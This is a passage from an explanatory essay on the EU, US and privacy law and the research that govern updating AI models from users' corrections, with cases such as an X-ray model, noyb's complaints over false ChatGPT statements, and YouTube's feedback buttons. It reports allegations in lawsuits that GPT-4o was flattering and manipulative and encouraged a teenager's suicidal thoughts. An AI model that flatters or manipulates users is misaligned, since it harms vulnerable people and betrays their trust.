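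The planned-change exemption may not help the first company, because it depends on what the provider wrote in its first conformity assessment, and a hiring tool from before the deadline may never have had one. The company could write a plan and have the tool assessed voluntarily, but that would give up much of the advantage of selling early. The grace period has one exception. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

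The European Union also dropped its plan for a compulsory template for how systems are monitored after sale. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. For regulated products, the Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements where existing product law gives equal protection. These include the article on feedback loops, so it is not yet certain which version of that duty will apply to medical devices.

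### Liability for what a model learns

Product liability law decides who pays when a product injures someone. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), must be in national law by 9 December 2026. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) specifies that it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The new rules therefore don't cover a model that was already on sale by then, unless the manufacturer later modifies it enough for the law to treat it as a new product.

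The directive treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble explains that people may expect software designers to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour therefore remains liable for the harm this causes, even if the model learned the behaviour from its users.

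A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from something within its control, including:

- software, such as an update;
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe;
- a substantial modification.

A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, so a company that runs a model on its own servers will usually be responsible both for the changes it made and for dangerous faults it failed to fix.

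The directive does not itself oblige anyone to provide updates, and a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists. If a company declined an update that would raise a model's accuracy from 94% to 95%, that alone would not make the old version defective. The company's position would be much worse if users' corrections had shown that the model failed dangerously on a particular kind of case. A manufacturer may argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but this would be difficult if it had a file of corrections describing the defect.

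It is less certain how far the rule on missing updates applies beyond security. The article refers to updates needed to maintain safety, but the preamble concentrates on security weaknesses. The passage of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31* also concentrates on security, linking a manufacturer's liability to a lack of security updates. Because the article is not limited to security, a court would still have good grounds to apply the rule to a medical model that had become dangerously inaccurate.

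The two laws also reinforce each other. If a manufacturer breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, the court presumes the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. Skipping a required assessment could therefore make a later claim easier to win. A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year limit on claims. Planned changes that don't count as substantial should not restart it, which is another reason to plan them.

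Many victims of a bad update would get no compensation under the directive, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. If a model wrongly refused someone a loan, they would have to rely on other laws, including data protection rules on correcting data and contesting decisions.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

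The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out how to handle planned changes in more detail, though only for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use. In December 2022, Congress empowered the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

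The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices, from December 2024, recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes specifically enough for the manufacturer to test each one. It also explains whether they will happen automatically or by hand, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with the standards it must meet.
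- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes affect one another, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The manufacturer of a medical device with a predetermined change control plan has to decide in advance which kinds of correction the model will learn from and what evidence will be enough, whereas a sceptical operator judges each correction as it arrives. Once the FDA has agreed to the plan, the manufacturer can adopt many corrections if the updated model passes the agreed tests.

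A change plan may only allow the manufacturer to replace one fixed model with another every few months, so having a plan doesn't mean that a device learns continuously. The guidance does allow for automatic updates. But in a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA said that the AI devices it had authorised typically had "locked" algorithms, which give the same output each time for the same input. The paper predates the law on change plans, so it doesn't show whether any device cleared since then learns continuously.

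### One diagnostic model under both sets of rules

A hypothetical model flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung. Radiologists mark its mistakes, and the developer wants to learn from them. In the EU, the model would normally need an independent assessment as a medical device, which would make it high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028. In the US, it would need FDA clearance.

Before release, the developer writes a plan to retrain the model every three months on corrections that two other radiologists have confirmed. The developer will release the new version only if, on a fixed set of 2,000 X-rays, it finds at least 368 of the 400 collapsed lungs (92%) and wrongly flags no more than 128 of the other 1,600 X-rays (8%). The results must also stay above a set minimum for each hospital and age group.

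The first version finds 376 of the 400. After three months, the retrained model finds 380 and passes every other test, so the developer can release it. A later version that finds 366 fails, even if radiologists prefer it. The limits are fixed, so small declines can't add up indefinitely. The table shows how the main rules would probably apply to what happens next, assuming that the AI Act's rules for medical devices already apply and that the regulators accepted the plan.

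| Event | EU AI Act | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| A planned update passes every test | No new assessment | No new application |
| The developer adds images from a new type of scanner, which the plan doesn't mention | New assessment if the change affects compliance | New application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| Radiologists keep noting broken ribs, so the developer adds a warning for them | New assessment, because the purpose has changed | New application |
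| Corrections show that the model misses collapsed lungs on portable X-rays, and the developer does nothing | Breach of the duty to correct, disable or withdraw the system if it no longer meets the requirements | Possible recall if the risk is serious |

The last case fits least well with the claim that the law favours leaving a model alone, because doing nothing is the worst legal choice there. But the plan may not cover a repair, and a new assessment takes time. The developer could warn hospitals and stop the model from reading portable X-rays while it prepares the application. If the developer had expected problems with portable machines, it could have covered them in the plan and released the repair as soon as it passed the tests.

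If a hospital retrains its own copy outside the plan and the change is substantial, it becomes the provider under the AI Act. The European Union now lists the help that the original provider must then give, including technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing where relevant. Few hospitals will want a provider's duties just to use one specialist's good corrections, so they would do better to send the corrections to the developer.

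Even a planned update can cause problems in another system. In a second example, Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's developer retrains it on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm system's makers tested it with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though it hasn't changed. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. The developer of the X-ray model should therefore warn anyone whose system relies on its output before releasing even a planned update.

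A patient injured by the updated model could still bring a claim in the EU. Passing the planned tests would be useful evidence for the developer but would not prove the model was safe enough. If the update had taught the model to overlook small collapsed lungs, the developer would be responsible for a defect that did not exist in the original version.

Under the regulations, a developer is sometimes better off leaving this model unchanged. A developer with no known safety problem and no plan can avoid the cost of a new assessment by refusing all corrections. If it sold the model in the EU before August 2028, it can also avoid the high-risk rules for longer. A developer with a good plan has much less reason to refuse corrections, and one that knows of a dangerous fault can't safely do nothing.

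### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

General chatbots can be updated without these assessments. The legal risk from changing them has come mainly from lawsuits over alleged harm, several of which concern GPT-4o.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California state court. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods, and that OpenAI released a defective product without adequate warnings. In an amended complaint, they allege that the company had weakened its rules for conversations about suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Raine had misused the chatbot and that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

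Seven more suits followed in California that month, four of them over deaths by suicide. They allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously flattering and manipulative. By the end of 2025, no court had found that GPT-4o was defective or that it had caused any of these deaths.

The suits don't directly test whether a company is liable for learning from users' ratings. Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released the update that it later withdrew for flattering users, so that update can't have contributed to his death. His parents' case is about the model's earlier design and the company's earlier decisions. Any plaintiff who blames the withdrawn update would have to show that it changed the answers in question and that those answers contributed to the harm. This would be difficult because the update combined several changes and lasted only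 days.

A company facing such claims may worry that repairing a model will look like an admission. US federal courts generally don't allow a later repair as evidence that a product was defective. California's courts follow a similar rule for negligence, but in 1974 the state's Supreme Court held that the rule does not apply to strict product liability, in which plaintiffs needn't prove carelessness. Plaintiffs bringing that kind of claim could therefore use a later change to the model against the company. This gives the company some reason to delay a repair, but the reason is weak if the fault is still putting people at risk, because anyone harmed during the delay could also sue.

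## The cost of setting users' corrections aside

An operator that refuses to change a shared model may still have to change what its records or answers contain about one person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over their own data whatever stance an operator takes towards feedback:

- Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The operator must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.
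- Article 16 lets a person demand the correction of inaccurate data about her and the completion of incomplete data.
- Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where such a decision rests on a contract or her consent, she can ask for a human to step in, give her own view and contest the result.

The operator normally has a month to respond to a user's request. It can refuse a correction it doubts, but it must give its reasons and tell the user that she can complain to a regulator.

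The right to correction covers facts better than judgements. In 2017, under the law that the GDPR later replaced, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's exam answers are personal data, but that he can't use the right to correction to change wrong answers. By the same reasoning, a borrower can have a mistaken income figure corrected, but can't demand a better credit score because she disagrees with it. She would have to contest the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023, the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, so the company that calculates the score can't avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to a bank.

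The AI Act adds two weaker rights, neither of which lets a person demand a change to the model. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. A person seriously affected by a decision that relied on certain high-risk systems can also ask whoever used the system to explain its role. The explanation may show her which fact to correct, but this right may be of little use before December 2027, because the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems until then.

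### Correcting a record and leaving the model alone

An operator can often comply with these laws without changing the shared model. Suppose a lender uses the small classifier with three features, and its file describes an applicant as (1,0,0), which the classifier puts in class 3. She proves that she has feature 3. The lender corrects her file to (1,0,1) and reruns the classifier, which now returns class 2. The rules in the knowledge base stay the same, and nobody else's result changes.

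Correction A, which puts (1,1,1) in class 2, is harder because it accepts the features but disputes the class. A human reviewer can still overrule the classifier for one applicant. The lender then has to decide separately whether her case reveals a fault that affects other people. If it does, changing only her result leaves the fault in place for everyone who doesn't complain.

A language model's answers about a person come from parameters it also uses for every other topic, so there is no separate record to correct. Yang and colleagues found that editing many single facts can ruin the rest of a model's knowledge. Without changing the model, a company can still delete a stored conversation, block certain answers about a name, or have the system look up a reliable page before it answers. Blocking may hide true information and affect other people with the same name, and a lookup helps only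 if it finds the right page.

### False statements about named people

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has brought two complaints over false statements by ChatGPT. The first, announced in noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, concerned a public figure's date of birth. Fortune (2024) reported that the complainant was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. OpenAI had told him that it could only block answers about him, not correct the date. Austria's regulator tried to settle the case, then passed it to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI has its European base in Dublin. The complaint was still pending in late 2025, according to noyb's log of the proceedings, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

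noyb (2025) filed the second complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received 21 years in prison. All of this was false, but the answer had his home town and the number of his sons right. He complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. noyb then asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the answer and fine-tune the model so that it produced accurate results about him.

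By then, ChatGPT had begun to search the web, and noyb said it no longer identified Holmen as a murderer, though the false information remained in the system (Dawn, 2025). The regulator must decide whether a correct answer is enough or whether OpenAI must also change the underlying model. The Irish commission now leads the case, which noyb still listed as pending in late November 2026.

A third complaint, from the Netherlands, did end, but it was about access to personal data, not correction. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) reports OpenAI's answer that it does not link its training data to identities or have an index of the people in it. OpenAI could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but didn't find the complainant's. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future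 training runs and not to train on content from the account, but the promise did not change existing models. The commission treated the matter as settled when the complainant stopped replying.

European regulators have been firmer about the principle than about the remedy. In 2024, a joint taskforce took the preliminary view that OpenAI's warnings to users were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in PYMNTS's *European Data Protection Authorities to Investigate OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. It also held that technical impossibility is no excuse for breaking the law, according to The Decoder. Lawyers still disagree about whether an invented statement counts as personal data in the first place, a question Jansen raised in October 2026 in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. It may count only if it looks like a statement of fact, so an obviously fictional story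 may fall outside the law.

Courts have acted faster, mostly under other laws. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) describes a Munich case about AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Some summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams. The publishers wrote to Google, and when it did not respond properly, the court temporarily barred it from spreading the claims. The court treated the summaries as Google's own words. Google is contesting the ruling (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026).

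Results in American courts have been mixed. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. In July 2026, a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). That decision lets the case proceed but doesn't establish that Google is liable.

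### How people react when they can't correct a model

Most ignored corrections never lead to a legal claim, but the operator can still lose its users' goodwill. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues tested what happens when people see a model's reasoning and can't respond to it. They asked 180 people to imagine sorting their boss's email with a model that labelled each message as hockey or baseball. The model had learned from only 16 messages and was right 76.5% of the time. Half of the participants saw the three words that had most influenced the model. Some participants could correct its labels, some could tell it which words to use, and the rest could do neither.

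Explanations made people more frustrated, and being able to give feedback made them less frustrated. The two effects added up, so people who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback were the most frustrated. Among those who saw explanations, 81% said the model wasn't good enough, compared with 26% of the others. The explanations had shown them how poor its reasons were. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a model that was right 94.4% of the time, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. An operator with an accurate model is therefore less likely to frustrate users by leaving out a correction button, although almost all participants in both experiments wanted one.

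Many participants also expected the weak model to improve by itself. Of those who had given feedback, 82% thought it would now correctly handle a message it had previously got wrong, as did 53% of those who had given none. An operator that keeps its model fixed should tell users, because they will otherwise see each repeated mistake as a failure to learn.

The feedback in this experiment was also useful. When Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied it to separate copies of the weak model, one person's labels for 20 messages raised accuracy to 83.6% on average, and one person's choice of words raised it to 86.2%. Such large gains are likely only when a model has seen very little data.

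Asking users for corrections can itself reduce their trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs in which a system had supposedly marked the human faces. Some participants had to fix its mistakes by deleting and drawing boxes, and believed that the system learned from this between rounds. The others only said whether each result was right. Those who fixed mistakes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing a mistake makes it more memorable. But they required participants to correct every mistake, and people who choose when to give feedback may react differently.

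*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, published in July 2026, extended this work. Its first experiment used the same photographs, fixed the system's accuracy at 80%, and tested the effect of correcting the system separately from the effect of believing that it was learning. The belief made no significant difference. People who drew boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse, but the differences in trust and estimated accuracy were not significant this time. The evidence that correcting lowers trust therefore comes mainly from the 2020 experiment.

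Two further experiments used passages from history and computer science textbooks. Participants could change the list of words that best explained each label, and the choice of words is partly a matter of opinion. Giving this feedback had no effect on trust. Participants came to think that the system was improving whether or not they gave feedback, though its accuracy never changed. The researchers attribute the difference from the photograph results to how subjective the task was. That is plausible, but they did not vary subjectivity within a single experiment, and reading passages differs from checking photographs in other ways.

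The researchers told some participants that these systems were learning during the sessions, and those participants mostly believed it, although none of the systems learned anything. In the first 2026 experiment, they gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 to the statement that the system correctly used their feedback. An operator could probably keep users from noticing for a quarter of an hour that a feedback button does nothing, but this would be harder over months.

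### Buttons on YouTube

In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's feedback buttons with data from 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that recorded their recommendations. When a volunteer rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one kind of feedback or, in a control group, none. The researchers compared how often YouTube recommended similar videos. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. A dislike prevented only 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. YouTube objected that its buttons apply to particular videos and channels and aren't supposed to block whole topics.

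A later test by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, published in 2024, gave a much better result. Their automated accounts watched many videos on one topic, then tried to remove it from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of that topic's videos from the home page on average, but had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. YouTube may have improved the button since 2022. The accounts also had short, simple histories and pressed the button persistently, whereas real people have years of mixed viewing and may press it once. In the researchers' survey of 300 American users, 44% didn't know the button existed.

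### When the world changes and the model doesn't

Scepticism about users' corrections also does more harm over time, because a fixed model gets worse as new cases come to differ from its training data. Engineers call this concept drift. For example, spammers change their wording, and banks change the format of their messages. In 2022, Daniel Vela and colleagues trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from fields such as healthcare, transport, finance and weather. The models' performance declined with age in 91% of cases. Some models held steady for a long time and then failed quickly. These models predicted numbers and categories from structured records, and the 91% figure may not apply to language models, which can also look up recent information.

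The main argument for distrusting users weakens as a model ages, because it relied on a spam filter that was right 98% of the time. If users are still right 90% of the time, 1,000 checked messages produce these corrections:

| Filter's accuracy | Corrections | Share of corrections that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 116 | 16% |
| 90% | 180 | 50% |
| 80% | 260 | 69% |

The operator can detect the decline from the number of corrections without trusting any single correction. If 1,000 checked messages used to produce about 116 corrections and now produce 180, something has probably changed. The filter may have got worse, or users may have become more careless or begun checking harder messages. A sample of a few hundred messages with verified labels would show which. Honeycutt and colleagues point out that users may be the first to notice that a deployed system is getting worse, and an operator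 that discards their corrections loses this warning.

### Ways to keep a correction without changing the shared model

An operator can apply a doubtful correction only for the person who made it. If a user marks her bank's messages as genuine, the spam filter delivers them to her inbox and treats everyone else's mail as before. If she is wrong, the mistake affects only her own mail, and a saboteur can spoil only his own account. But the operator has to store and protect a set of exceptions for each user, and a thousand people who meet the same fault must each correct it. The method is also unsuitable where the result affects others. For example, a lender can't let a borrower's correction decide whether she gets a loan.

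The YouTube tests show that how well such corrections work depends on how the operator applies them. Users' satisfaction is a poor measure of this. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* describes earlier research in which people who could adjust a citation recommender found the same recommendations more relevant. The operator should therefore measure whether the unwanted result comes back.

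Corrections that could help everyone can go into a queue for experts. Suppose a reviewer judges 95% of corrections properly, and a second, equally good reviewer checks only those that the first has approved. For the 116 corrections to the filter that is 98% accurate, the results would be:

| Check | Corrections accepted | Share of these that are right | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 16% | 0 |
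| One reviewer | 22 | 78% | 116 |
| Two reviewers | 16 | 99% | 138 |

The second reviewer adds less than a fifth to the work because the first has already rejected most of the mistakes. At two minutes each, the reviews would take about four and a half hours and yield 16 sound corrections. That is practical for an X-ray model but not for a product with hundreds of millions of requests a day, unless the operator groups similar corrections and starts with the most harmful faults. The reviewers' mistakes must also be independent, which is less likely if both see the model's answer first. The evidence for such review queues is indirect. Peng and colleagues showed that feedback from a deployed chatbot becomes useful after careful filtering, but they used a language model for most of the sorting.

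Operators can use a log to preserve the corrections they turn down. Barker, Kallina and colleagues (2023) propose a standard format in *FeedbackLogs*. Developers first record the state of the data, the model and its measured performance. For each consultation, they then record whom they consulted and why, what they showed that person and how that person replied. They also list every change they considered, where in the system it applies, why they chose it and its measured effect. If they decide to do nothing, they record why. The log ends with the state of the system after all the changes.

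In one example, a clinician gave the developers of a chatbot for asthma patients a list of questions. Fine-tuning the model on the answers gave unstable results, so the developers made the questions a test that the model had to pass. The log records both the clinician's advice and the reason for not training on it. Another example, hypothetical but using real measurements, shows why developers should record the effect of each change separately. An image classifier had to be right on at least 50% of a set of deliberately difficult pictures but managed 34%. Two changes raised its accuracy to 47% and 48% separately, and to 55% together.

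Barker and colleagues interviewed three practitioners, who expected logs to help with audits and communication between teams. Two of them worried about having to chase colleagues for entries, and two about organising the logs in a large company. Someone also has to decide who may read and edit them. Practitioners filled in three logs for real projects, but nobody has tested whether keeping a log leads to better models or fairer treatment of feedback. The format suits a consultation with a clinician better than millions of clicks, which an operator would have to summarise. An entry about a dangerous fault may also help to establish the company's liability for a missing safety update. But without a log, the operator can't tell how often users have already made corrections like the one it refused today.

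An appeal gives the person a second hearing, which the GDPR already requires for some automated decisions. It takes staff time, and it helps only if the reviewer has enough authority and information to overrule the model. YouTube's figures on Content ID, which automatically matches uploaded videos with copyrighted material, give an idea of what appeals can find. The system made more than 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them, and 60% of the disputes ended in the uploader's favour.

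Some of those uploaders won because the copyright holder didn't reply in time, so the figure overstates how often Content ID was wrong in the disputed cases. Even so, people who objected often had valid objections. The small number of disputes is weak evidence about whether the other 99% of claims were right, since some people don't know that they can object and others expect to lose. An operator can learn more by checking a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. When an appeal succeeds, the operator should also look for other people affected by the same fault, as most of them will never appeal.
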